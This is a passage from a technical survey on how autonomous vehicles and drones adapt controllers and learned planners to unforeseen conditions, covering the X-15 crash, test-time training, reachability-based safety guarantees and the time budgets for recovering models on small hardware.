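| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The method in the fourth row uses the same update rule but replaces φ with a constant, so comparing it with the last row shows what the learned functions contribute. The learned functions reduced the error in every wind, most clearly in the varying one. Functions learned on a drone about half as heavy worked nearly as well. The last three columns cover winds stronger than those in the training flights. The error grew in these winds, but Neural-Fly remained the most accurate. One control step took about 10 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small,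 inexpensive computer.

These results show adaptation to a stronger form of a familiar disturbance. A broken propeller arm may produce forces that no combination of the learned functions can predict well. Neural-Fly also only follows a path that a separate planner has chosen. If the damaged drone can no longer make a turn, better tracking won't help, and the planner has to choose a different path.

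### Correcting a planner without retraining it

A learned planner may have no separate coefficient for grip or steering response that could be updated with new data. Many such planners use a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the car follows each candidate path. The world model learns during training how closely a car follows its planned paths. If the controller, steering or brakes then respond differently than they did in training, the predictions are wrong even though nothing in the scene has changed.

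Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Plans Are Not Executions* that predicting the path the car will really follow and giving it to the world model hardly improves planning. Across ten unfamiliar controller settings in the driving simulator NAVSIM, this raised the planner's average score from 87.98 to only 88.02 out of 100. They attribute this to the world model having been trained on plans. If the steering responds late, the predicted path already includes the delay, but the world model treats that path as a new plan and adds its usual response on top.

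ExecutionBridge gives the world model the original plan and corrects the predicted future instead. One network reads pairs of planned and executed paths and condenses them into a short numerical description of how this car responds. A second network uses that description to adjust the part of the prediction that concerns the car itself, changing that part by at most 20% of its size. The planner, world model and scoring network stay frozen.

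| Method | All scenes | Scenes where the frozen planner scored below 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen planner | 87.98 | 32.0 |
| Planned path replaced by predicted path | 88.02 | 36.5 |
| Correction without information about the controller | 88.07 | 35.2 |
| ExecutionBridge | 88.59 | 46.1 |

The overall gain is small, and the gain in difficult scenes partly reflects how Zhao and colleagues selected them. They chose scenes in which one planner did badly, and almost any altered planner would look better there. In the third row, a correction that uses no information about the controller gains only 3 points, which gives a rough estimate of this effect. Most of the 14-point improvement therefore seems to come from information about how the car responds.

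ExecutionBridge needs little data. In a test on five controller settings, 64 pairs of paths worked as well as 1,024. But the pairs came from varied manoeuvres, which a car on a straight road would not produce. If each path lasts four seconds, driving 64 of them in a row also takes more than four minutes. The system computes its description once and stores it, so a car that reaches ice halfway through a trip would need new pairs and a new description. The tests varied the controller's style, delay and steering strength, but did not include a sudden loss of grip.

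### The crash of the X-15

Adaptation can make a vehicle harder to control, as it did in the loss of an X-15 rocket plane on November 15, 1967. X-15s flew at up to Mach 6.7 and above most of the atmosphere, where their control surfaces had almost no effect. In denser air, small movements of these surfaces had a strong effect. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, to handle this variation.

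The X-15's adaptive controller compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the desired rate and multiplied the difference by a gain to set the control surfaces. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. This method required no accurate model of the aircraft and gave nearly the same handling in very different conditions.

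A simplified calculation shows the danger. Let e be the error in the rate of rotation, k the gain and b the effect of the control surfaces:

e(t+1) = (1 − k·b) · e(t)

In thin air, with b = 0.1 and k = 5, each step halves the error. If the aircraft descends until b is 0.5 and the gain k is still 5, each step multiplies the error by −1.5. Each correction then overshoots, and an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4. The control surfaces also take time to move, which adds further delay, so a correction can arrive when the aircraft already needs the opposite one.

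*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a NASA review by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight. One minute after launch, an electric motor in an experiment on the wing began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had tested this equipment for the conditions of the flight. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported warning lights and the loss of two stabilising dampers, while ground control kept telling him that he looked good. The aircraft gradually turned away from its direction of flight. Adams was using a display with two modes, and his control inputs suggest that he misread which one was on.

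About four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. He came out of it half a minute later, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to the limits of their travel, as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

NASA's public account also attributes the oscillation in the dive to the adaptive controller. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. Adams should have switched it off when he changed to manual control, but his workload was extreme. They trace the start of the accident to the electrical fault, and believe ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. The adaptive controller was therefore one of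 several causes, and was decisive only at the end.

The controller's weakness was already known. According to NASA's 1971 report, pilot commands and stray signals could lower its gains at the wrong moments, and the gains could also get so high that the aircraft's motions grew. The controller was still used on 65 flights, including the fatal one, and handled reentry better than the fixed controllers in the other two X-15s. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the only fatal one in aerospace involving a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control.

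Modern adaptive controllers come with proofs of stability. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with one, and it recovered where a reconstruction of the MH-96 did not. They assumed that the electrical fault removed 80% of one control surface's effect, and their simulation didn't reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. They also write that a modern controller would have flown every X-15 mission safely. One simulated fault can't support that claim, especially since a better controller would not have corrected the confusing display or the reassurances from the ground.

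### Safety guarantees with an uncertain model

Engineers can allow for errors in a learned model by calculating every state that the vehicle might reach. This is reachability analysis. The model's prediction gets an error term d, and the engineers assume a limit D on its size:

dx/dt = f(x, u) + d, with |d| ≤ D

Suppose a car's predicted path keeps it 1.2 metres from the kerb, and the prediction of its sideways acceleration is off by at most 0.5 m/s². After 2 seconds without a correction, the car is at most ½ · 0.5 · 2² = 1 metre from its predicted position, so it can't hit the kerb. If ice increases the error to 1.5 m/s², the car could be 3 metres from its predicted position, which is enough to hit the kerb. The first calculation no longer applies because it assumed an error of at most 0.5 m/s².

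*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) accounts for the controller's ability to react. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller acts to keep the vehicle safe while the model error takes its worst value within assumed limits. The solution is a set of states from which the controller is guaranteed to keep the vehicle safe, provided the real error stays within those limits in every state.

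Five neural networks were trained on the vehicle's motion, and the limits were set at three standard deviations of their predictions. In a test, the controller kept a small wheeled robot carrying a load inside a marked area in two runs from different starting points. A controller that ignored model error let the robot leave the area in both of its runs.

As with ensembles of driving models, the networks can make similar predictions that are all wrong. If someone adds a second load to the robot, the limits may stay narrow even though every prediction is inaccurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may not match the real errors.

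Choosing much wider limits isn't a general solution, because a planner that has to allow for every conceivable error may find no action that counts as safe, including stopping. In a pendulum simulation, Wang and colleagues also set the limits by conformal prediction. This method used the same limits everywhere, wide enough for the regions where the model was worst, and the resulting safe set was empty.

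A vehicle can instead estimate the error as it travels and recalculate which states it could reach. Rober, Mahesh and colleagues (2023) tested this on a small uncrewed boat in *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances*. They cut both thrusters to 30% of the commanded output, and the boat slowed from 1 to 0.7 metres per second even at full power. The software registered the loss as a disturbance and predicted positions closer to the boat, matching its lower speed. A computer at the command station took about a millisecond to calculate 20 sets of positions covering the next 8 seconds.

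The proof for this method assumes a known limit on how quickly the disturbance can change. Current and wind may stay within such a limit, but a sudden thruster failure may not. In a simulation, both thrusters suddenly dropped to half strength at 4 seconds, and the estimate had settled by 12 seconds. The reachable sets grew in the meantime, which is a sensible response to uncertainty, but the proof doesn't cover the jump.

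The stability result for Neural-Fly instead bounds the drone's eventual distance from its planned path by a sum that grows with the measurement noise, the speed at which the wind changes, and the part of the force that the learned functions can't represent. A modest surprise therefore loosens this bound without invalidating it. But no one can know during the flight how large the unrepresented force will become, so the formula can't be used to predict whether the drone will clear a wall.

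A runtime monitor can at least check the assumption behind a guarantee by comparing the vehicle's measured motion with the prediction. If the two differ by more than D allows, after accounting for sensor noise, the planner should stop relying on the old safe set. The vehicle then needs another plan, but a prepared stop or landing may depend on the brakes or rotors that have just changed.

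## Revising decisions for a situation nobody modelled

A damaged propeller changes the value of something the planner already represents, but when the design model leaves something out, the planner may have no value to update.

Suppose a planner leaves a gap of w metres beside any obstacle, with w = 2, and then meets a nervous horse that needs 5 metres. Raising w to 5 would protect the horse, but the car would then swing into the oncoming lane at every parked van. No single value suits both. The planner needs another input h, which is 1 for a horse and 0 for anything else:

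gap = w₁ + w₂·h

Setting w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 makes both gaps right, but a person or a system has to supply the category, a way to recognise it in the sensor data, and evidence of how much room it needs.

Dusparic and Cardozo (2021) write in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* that a system facing an unknown situation has to work out which new kinds of information matter, build new behaviour without losing the old, and sometimes replace a goal it can no longer reach. They note that early work changed only how finely a system divided information it already had, for example by splitting "cold" into degrees of cold.

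### The planner's own uncertainty

One approach, test-time training, uses no outside information. It updates a trained model's parameters during use, based on the inputs the model receives. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Hydra-MDP, a learned planner that scores 8,192 fixed paths and picks the highest-scoring one.

Centaur samples 100 of these paths and groups them by direction: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right. It adds up the scores in each group and divides by the overall total, which gives five shares, p₁ to p₅. The Cluster Entropy measures how evenly the score is spread:

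H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

H is 0 if one direction has the entire score and about 1.61 if all five have equal shares. The software calculates how each parameter affects H, averages the results over four earlier frames, and changes the parameters slightly to lower H. It updates only the part of the network that scores paths, not the part that handles perception.

A simplified case with two directions and ten paths in each shows why this can help. On the left, one path scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0.2, while all ten on the right score 0.6. The original planner picks the 0.9 path. But the scores total 2.7 on the left and 6.0 on the right, so lowering the entropy favours the right, and a large enough update changes the decision. Sima and colleagues show such a case at a roundabout, where following the isolated high score would have taken the car left into oncoming traffic.

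The same calculation can also make a mistake worse. If the planner misreads the scene and gives all ten left-hand paths 0.7, the left has the larger total, and the update strengthens the wrong choice. Lowering the entropy makes the scores more decisive, but it cannot show that they are wrong or add a category such as "horse".

Centaur nevertheless improved results on navtest, a set of 12,146 recorded frames from the NAVSIM simulator. For each frame, the planner produces a four-second path, and the simulator scores it as

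score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC stands for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. The fallback in the table replaces an uncertain plan with the nearest of 20 generally safe paths.

| Method | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
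| Hydra-MDP | 98.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| With fallback | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 10.4 | 65.3 |
| Centaur | 99.5 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| Human driver | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The fallback was slightly safer than Centaur but scored lower, almost entirely because it made less progress. Under this formula, a perfectly safe and comfortable plan that makes no progress scores 58.

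The comparison is also weak evidence against fallbacks in general, because the published figures are inconsistent. According to the paper's detection results, the trigger flags about 32% of frames. Replacing that many plans could not lower average progress below about 55, yet the reported average fell to 10. The detection results also imply that 15.6% of Hydra-MDP's plans scored zero, which would cap its average score at 84.4.

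Centaur's gain is small but plausible. Over three training runs, it averaged 92.1 on the official leaderboard, compared with 91.3 for a three-model version of Hydra-MDP and 91.9 for test-time training with a different entropy measure.

Sima and colleagues also built navsafe, a set of 229 difficult frames from navtest:

| Situation | Frames | Hydra-MDP | Centaur | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 7 | 32.6 | 76.5 | 96.4 |
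| Uncommon traffic sign | 12 | 59.6 | 85.2 | 95.8 |
| Bad weather | 39 | 35.7 | 60.2 | 90.7 |
| Yielding, e.g. to pedestrians | 11 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 91.5 |
| All ten situations | 229 | 56.5 | 74.1 | 94.7 |

The ten categories average 48 for Hydra-MDP and 72 for Centaur, which doesn't match the planners' overall scores, but the gain is large either way. Part of the gain probably comes from the selection, as with ExecutionBridge's difficult scenes, because the researchers began their search by sorting recordings by Hydra-MDP's performance. The drop in yielding is worrying even with only 11 frames, because it involves pedestrians.

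Much of the improvement presumably came from making better use of knowledge already in Hydra-MDP. The update didn't help where the planner was confident in a wrong path. In one published example, it raised the scores of two better paths, but not enough to overtake the original choice. The same problem would arise with a car that recognises a flood but is still highly confident in a path through it.

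### Feedback from the next frame

In *EvoPSF*, Jin, Qian and colleagues (2025) warn that training on planning entropy can reinforce wrong decisions. Their method therefore uses entropy only to decide when to update, and bases the update itself on what other road users do next.

When the entropy passes a threshold, EvoPSF selects the 35 objects to which the planner's network gives the most weight. It compares each object's predicted position with the position the car detects one frame later, and adds up the errors:

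L = Σ (|x_predicted − x_detected| + |y_predicted − y_detected|)

If the model places a cyclist at (12.0, 3.0) and the car then detects her at (11.2, 3.5), the error adds 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 to the total, L. A small change to the parameters then reduces L. EvoPSF ignores detections with a confidence below 0.5.

Jin and colleagues tested this on SparseDrive, another learned planner, and compared it with an update that only minimised entropy. The table gives the percentage of plans that led to a collision.

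| Test | No update | Entropy only | EvoPSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cities as in training | 0.097 | 0.131 | 0.090 |
| Trained in Singapore, tested in Boston | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Artificial rain | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.128 |
| Artificial fog | 0.763 | 0.820 | 0.749 |
| Artificial snow | 1.084 | 1.139 | 1.070 |

Minimising entropy was worse than doing nothing in all six tests. This supports the objection to learning without feedback, but it doesn't refute Centaur's results, because Jin and colleagues used a different planner and did not group paths by direction. Their entropy update also made object detection worse, so it evidently affected perception, which Centaur leaves unchanged.

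EvoPSF's gains are consistent but small, and the method depends heavily on its confidence filter. Without the filter, the collision rate in the Boston test rose from 0.18% to 0.55%, and object detection almost collapsed, because the model was learning from its own false detections. But the filter is a drawback for unknown unknowns. An object that the car has never learned to recognise may well produce a low-confidence detection, and EvoPSF would then ignore it, even though this is the kind of object it most needs to learn about.

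In Tempe, this kind of feedback would have exposed the mistaken prediction that Herzberg was standing still, provided the detections passed the filter. But one small correction to a network's parameters is unlikely to teach it that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks.

### Demonstrations from an expert

An expert can supply information that the car's sensors and past training don't contain. Filos and colleagues tried this in 2020 with AdaRIP, the adaptive version of their ensemble planner. When disagreement among the ensemble's models triggers a request, the expert provides a path. AdaRIP drives it, stores the scene and path as a new training example, and updates the models before continuing.

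On the unfamiliar CARLA routes where the original planner did worst, the success rate rose with more demonstrations. Filos and colleagues plot the gains as curves but don't give a single summary number. The expert in these tests was the simulator's autopilot, which responds immediately. A person giving remote assistance would need time to understand the scene and could tire.

AdaRIP also gets no help with mistakes that all its models share. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many examples and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

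### Failure logs

Demonstrations of rare failures take time to collect, so *DriveAnchor* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a system from the delivery company Meituan, uses simpler feedback based on how far the car gets along a path before it hits something. Training takes place away from the road, and a software update can later deliver the improved planner to the cars.

DriveAnchor starts from 2,398 recorded paths, which a network adjusts to fit the scene. To improve the network, the software shifts one of its output paths towards and away from similar recorded paths and checks each version for collisions with fixed obstacles and road edges. If the original path hits a kerb at point 30 of 80, a version shifted to the left might hit it at point 50, and one shifted to the right at point 20. Both results favour the left, so training moves the output that way without anyone having to demonstrate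 the correct path.

In a test on 10,000 scenes, this training cut the share of candidate paths that led to a collision in the first four seconds from 27.2% to 2.9%. But average driving scores in nuPlan simulations rose only from 74.3 to 74.7, probably because the planner already rejected many bad candidates before choosing one. On 21,082 of the company's own simulated cases, the net gain was 215 passes, or about 1%.

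Yan and colleagues propose using the method to fix a rare failure using only a few logs, but their main experiment used 2.5 million training samples. They leave the efficiency of such fixes to future work. The feedback also covers only fixed obstacles and road edges, so a car could learn from it to avoid a barrier around wet concrete but not to anticipate a pedestrian.

DriveAnchor also lets a developer change the corridor that the planner has to follow, which is quicker because it requires no retraining. In 25 lane-changing cases, corridor guidance raised the average score from 77.2 to 82.1, and the collision training added another 1.4 points. The guidance works only if the developer already knows which corridor would solve the problem.

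### New categories and actions

None of these methods explicitly adds a category to the planner. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) describes a way to add categories to the perception system. A network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or car, and a separate detector flags objects that fit none of the classes. A person decides which of these objects the system should learn. The software then searches stored images for similar objects, using a description such as "e-scooter" or an example picture, and trains a small additional network on the results.

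The researchers added 16 classes to the original 19, including dogs, shopping carts and concrete barriers. The overlap between each object's predicted and true areas, as a share of the two areas combined, averaged 77.8% for the new classes and 80.3% for the original ones. Scooters reached only 61% and crutches 55%. Detection was less dependable, with an F1 score of 80% on one collection of obstacles and 54% on another, and the system can't learn an object it never flags.

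A new label identifies an object but gives the planner no information about how it moves or how much room it needs. In the horse example, the perception system can now set h to 1, but w₂ is still zero.

Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, address this second part. Their software agent has a decision network, a diagram of the variables it knows, the actions it can take, how these affect one another, and which outcomes earn a reward. It picks the action a with the highest expected reward, given its observations e:

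EU(a | e) = Σ P(s | a, e) · R(s)

The sum is over the possible outcomes s, where P is the probability of an outcome and R is its reward. In one example, a farming agent's model leaves out fungus and fungicide, so neither appears in the sum. More harvests would improve the agent's estimates for the fertilisers in its model, but would probably never lead the agent to consider fungicide.

The agent can detect that something is missing, however. If two harvests match in every variable it knows but earn different rewards, its list of variables must be incomplete. Contradictory advice is another clue. Suppose an expert tells a car to pass one stopped lorry and wait behind another, and the two scenes are identical in all the car's variables. The car can infer that it lacks a variable, such as whether someone is unloading, but not which one. Innes and colleagues' agent then asks the expert what was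 different. Each answer introduces at most one new concept, which the agent adds to the network before re-estimating the connections.

The researchers tested this on ten random problems with 21 yes-or-no variables and rewards between 0 and 50. The agent began with two of the variables and received 3,000 pieces of evidence. The table shows how much less reward per decision its final policy earned than the best possible one.

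| Agent | Easiest problem | Hardest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never extends its model | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Extends its model after advice | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

More advice didn't always help. An expert who intervened at almost every mistake improved the agent's early decisions but left it with a slightly worse final policy, because each message replaced a trial the agent could have learned from.

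This is the clearest demonstration here of an agent adding a missing concept to its decisions, but the conditions were far easier than driving. Each problem involved a single decision, the expert was always truthful, and the agent could perceive a new concept as soon as it heard the word. The test for missing variables also works only if rewards don't vary randomly, whereas on the road a gust of wind can make two identical manoeuvres end differently. Combining this method with Shoeb and colleagues' approach could let an agent both recognise an object and account for it in decisions, but neither group tested this.

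### General knowledge and language

A model trained on general text and images may have learned a concept that is missing from the driving data, as in Waymo's example of the burning vehicle. Vision-language-action models are meant to use such knowledge for driving. They take in camera images, often produce a written assessment of the scene, and output a path or control commands.

Developers have tested these models in closed loop, where the car's actions affect what happens next. Guan and colleagues describe SimLingo, which combines closed-loop driving with training to align language and actions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a reasoning model aimed at rare situations and tests it in closed-loop simulation and on real vehicles. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* proposes a more limited role, in which a language model adjusts the settings of a conventional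 planner during the drive.

A good driving score alone does not show that a model's written reasoning improved its driving, because the model could have learned the manoeuvre from its driving data and produced a plausible explanation alongside it. Guan and colleagues therefore distinguish language that helps in training, language that guides the plan during the drive, and language that explains the drive afterwards. They argue that developers should judge these models by their paths and recovery from errors.

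*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly argues that existing driving evaluations do not directly test whether a model's written reasoning explains the path it chooses. A direct test changes the text and checks whether the path changes with it. If a model writes that a flooded road is impassable, replacing "impassable" with "shallow" should affect the plan. If the car takes the same path either way, the model's knowledge of floods isn't affecting the controls through the text.

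A model can make the right decision in words and still produce a path that doesn't carry it out, a gap that several 2026 papers treat as a current problem. One of them, *DriveMA* (2026), replaces long reasoning with one short statement of the intended manoeuvre. It then trains the model to produce a path that matches, since the short statement alone doesn't close the gap.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) derives the explanation for a path from the planner's internal state. This should make the explanation more faithful to how the planner produced the path, but it also limits the explanation to what the planner represents. A planner with no variable for water depth could not explain the danger of a flood or base a decision on it.

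General knowledge can also fail far from the training data. Jin and colleagues caution that language-based models are not guaranteed to handle new situations in very different environments. For now, these models are the most direct way to give a planner concepts its engineers never listed, but a correct written assessment is weak evidence that the car will act on it.

### Forgetting old skills

The horse example shows how forgetting happens. The planner has just gained the input h but still uses w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, so it leaves 2 metres beside the horse when it should leave 5. Ordinary training splits the 3-metre correction between the two weights because both affect the gap. The weights become 3.5 and 1.5, and the gap for the horse is now 5 metres. But the gap for a parked van, which depends only on w₁, has grown from 2 metres to 3.5.

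Yan and colleagues observed something similar in a real planner. When they fine-tuned Diffusion Planner, a publicly available model, on recorded human driving, its overall score hardly changed, falling from 78.5 to 78.2, but its lane-changing score fell from 77.2 to 74.0. In one of the four test settings, the lane-changing score fell from 59.6 to 31.1. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 25 lane-changing cases across all four settings. The collision training left the planner's lane-changing score unchanged.

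One way to prevent forgetting is to freeze the old parameters. If w₁ stays at 2, training has to put the whole correction into w₂, and both gaps are then correct. Shoeb and colleagues freeze their original network for this reason. However, the model grows with each network added. Each has about 1.3 million parameters, so 16 separate ones would add roughly 21 million to the original 31.6 million. Freezing also prevents training from correcting errors in the old parameters.

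Innes and colleagues' agent can revise old beliefs, but it carries over what it has learned about likely connections whenever it adds a variable. A version that discarded this knowledge ended with an error of 0.78 on the easiest problem, compared with 0.34 for the original agent. Replay, another common method, mixes old examples into the new training, but it protects only the skills those examples cover.

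### Testing a planner that changes itself

A safety test applies to the parameters the planner had during the test. If a fleet drives 30 million kilometres without an incident and each car then updates its own planner, the record no longer applies directly to any of the updated planners. A thousand cars that learn from different streets end up with a thousand different planners, and a fault in one may not appear in the others.

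Developers could instead test the update method by running many simulated drives and checking the planner after each change. The tests would have to include long sequences of changes, because a harmless change can lead to a dangerous one. Sima and colleagues scored single four-second plans, which gives little evidence of how a planner would perform after hours of updates. Jin and colleagues found that updating at every frame, rather than only when the planner was uncertain, slightly increased collisions in the Boston test.

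Limiting what can change makes testing easier. Centaur modifies only the scoring part of its network, and a car could also return to its original parameters after each unusual scene. Shoeb and colleagues note that certification may restrict changes to a released model, which is another reason to leave the original network unchanged. Even then, adding a category can alter the car's behaviour. If part of a pedestrian is mislabelled as a new "shopping cart" class, the planner may leave too little room.

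Changes to goals are even harder to test, because passing the old tests may no longer mean success. Dusparic and Cardozo suggest that a system that can't reach its goal could first tell a person which alternatives it can reach. They also question whether systems should redefine their own goals without supervision, and argue that work on encoding ethical rules should come first.

Updating the system offline, as Yan and colleagues do, avoids much of this difficulty because engineers can test a single new version before any car uses it. But the first car to encounter an unexpected situation still has to handle it with the old version.

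## How much time there is to respond

A car that meets a surprise before its software has learned about it has little time to notice the problem and act. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Software Optimizations for Fast Model Recovery on Reconfigurable Architectures*, express the limit as a constraint:

t_U ≤ t_h − t_r − t_a

If nobody intervenes, a fault or change becomes a hazard, such as a collision, at time t_h after it begins. Whoever has to respond needs time t_r to react, and the corrective action takes time t_a. That leaves the software at most t_U = t_h − t_r − t_a to detect the change and work out the new dynamics. For example, if a failing motor would bring a drone down after 5 seconds, its operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, and an emergency landing takes 2 seconds, the software has at most 1.5 seconds.

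Xu and colleagues assume that a human responds, which makes t_r a second or more. In a driverless car, t_r is the length of a planning cycle, around 0.1 seconds. They suggest that t_U can range from microseconds in aviation and milliseconds in autonomous vehicles to minutes in automated insulin delivery. Many hazards on the road and in the air leave more time than the microseconds and milliseconds they suggest.

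### A car on snow

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a road that its planner takes to be dry. If it brakes as hard as its tyres allow, it stops within

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is again the grip coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². With μ = 0.8, the car needs 25.5 metres. On snow, with μ = 0.3, it needs 68 metres. A planner that waits until the car is 25.5 metres from a stationary queue and then brakes fully on snow will hit the queue at nearly 16 m/s.

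Now suppose the queue is 120 metres ahead when the car reaches the snow at 20 m/s. The car needs 68 metres to stop, so it can travel another 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, before it must brake. One planning cycle takes 0.1 seconds, which leaves 2.5 seconds to detect the snow. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have only 1.1 seconds to detect it. The calculation has to use distance because braking delays the car's arrival at the queue. Comparing the 6.8 seconds needed to stop with the 6 seconds needed to reach the queue at constant speed would wrongly suggest that a crash is unavoidable.

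The car travels another 20 metres for each second that passes before it detects the slippery road. If detection takes 4 seconds instead of 2.5, the car starts braking with 38 metres left and hits the queue at about 13 m/s.

### A drone and a thrown ball

A small drone may have only a fraction of a second. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, threw balls at a 2 kg quadrotor that used radar to dodge them. They count a collision if the centres of the ball and the drone come within 0.8 metres of each other. To move sideways by that distance y, with an acceleration a of 15 m/s², the drone needs

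√(2y/a) = √(1.6/15) ≈ 0.33 seconds

In the fastest encounter, a tennis ball and the drone approached each other at 14.6 m/s. If the radar first detects a ball at that closing speed from 8 metres away, the ball reaches the 0.8-metre limit 0.49 seconds later. The dodge takes 0.33 seconds, which leaves the software 0.16 seconds to start it.

It is typically fast enough. The median time from first detection to the dodge command was 0.075 seconds indoors and 0.048 seconds outdoors. But in one outdoor throw the software took 0.22 seconds to decide, which would have been too slow in this example.

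The drone avoided the ball in all 20 indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres. It started dodging as early as the formula requires in only 8 of the 15 outdoor manoeuvres in forward flight. The formula is cautious because it assumes that the ball is heading straight for the drone's centre and ignores the drone's own braking. These were real flights, but they tested a hazard that the designers had prepared for, and the software ignores anything that moves over the ground at less than 1 m/s.

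### The time needed to recover equations

Model recovery, which estimates a system's equations from its signals, has taken far longer in tests. Xu and colleagues timed a version of SINDY, the kind of regression method SPIE-AD uses for its first fit, on a PYNQ-Z2. This small board has a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange for a particular task. The method took 21.23 seconds for what they call an "autonomous car". A car at 20 m/s travels about 425 metres in that time, eight times the 52 metres available in the snow example. Xu and colleagues call this performance inadequate for a vehicle.

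The figure may not come from a car. *Model Recovery at the Edge under Resource Constraints for Physical AI* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) reports exactly the same time and memory use for a different method on a model of lynx and hare populations, so at least one of the labels must be wrong. The figure still gives a rough idea of how long such a board needs for a small set of equations.

Sending the data to a more powerful computer elsewhere would not solve the problem. In three medical examples in the same paper, the transfer alone took between 27 and 125 seconds.

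### Why solving step by step is slow

Many recovery methods, like SPIE-AD, contain a neural network governed by differential equations. A solver finds the network's state by adding up the changes in small steps. Take the equation

dh/dt = −h

with h = 1 at the start and steps of 0.1. Each step multiplies h by 0.9, which gives 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and, after six steps, 0.53. No step can begin until the previous one has finished, so extra processors can't share the work. When Xu and colleagues profiled a network with a six-step solver, the solver took 88% of the time of each forward pass, the calculation that turns the network's input into its output. Training repeats that pass many times.

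A network can instead learn to calculate the state at the end of the interval directly. In the example, the exact value after 0.6 units of time is 0.55 times the starting value, so a network that has learned this factor needs one multiplication instead of six steps.

MERINDA, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, uses this idea. It replaces the solver inside the network with a gated recurrent unit, which updates its state once per reading:

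h(t) = z·h(t−1) + (1 − z)·c

The unit calculates a candidate value c from the new reading and the old state. It also calculates a number z between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old state to keep. If the old state is 1, c is 0.5 and z is 0.8, the new state is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Another layer of the network converts the states into coefficients for the recovered equations and drops the coefficients close to zero.

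Every update follows the same sequence of operations, so engineers can give each operation its own part of the chip. The chip can then process several readings at once, as on an assembly line. MERINDA still uses step-by-step solving during training, when a conventional solver runs the recovered equations, as in SPIE-AD.

### Speed, energy and accuracy

The redesign reduced the clock cycles per forward pass, but the fastest version needs a much larger chip. The last column gives the number of look-up tables, the basic logic units of an FPGA. The PYNQ-Z2 has 53,200 look-up tables.

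| Design | Cycles per pass | Look-up tables |
|---|---|---|
| Network with step-by-step solver | 1,201 | 27,368 |
| Recurrent unit | 1,045 | 10,458 |
| Recurrent unit, stages in parallel | 380 | 19,480 |
| Same, with more access to memory | 190 | 276,047 |

Replacing the solver saved only 13% of the cycles. Most of the improvement came from running the stages in parallel, which the recurrent unit makes possible. Xu and colleagues advertise a 6.3-fold speedup for a version that needs about five times as many look-up tables as the board has. The version that fits is 3.2 times faster than the original. They also report that the plain recurrent unit produces results 44 times as often as the old design. That comparison is doubtful, because the listed interval between the old design's results is ten times as long as a whole pass.

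A pass of 380 cycles takes about 2 microseconds at the board's clock speed of 173 MHz. Recovering a model takes much longer, because training repeats the pass and adjusts the network each time. On the insulin task, MERINDA took 254 seconds on the board, compared with 563 seconds on a mobile graphics processor. The board is fast enough for an insulin pump that updates its model every five minutes, but too slow for a car.

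Xu and colleagues also tested a smaller network on the insulin task. The board took 55 seconds and a workstation GPU took 164. The board used 262 joules and the GPU 29,944, a 114-fold difference that matters for a device with a small battery. Xu and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable, but the board's error was 69% higher, at 5.37 compared with 3.18 for the GPU.

### The F-8 simulation and the five-second pilot

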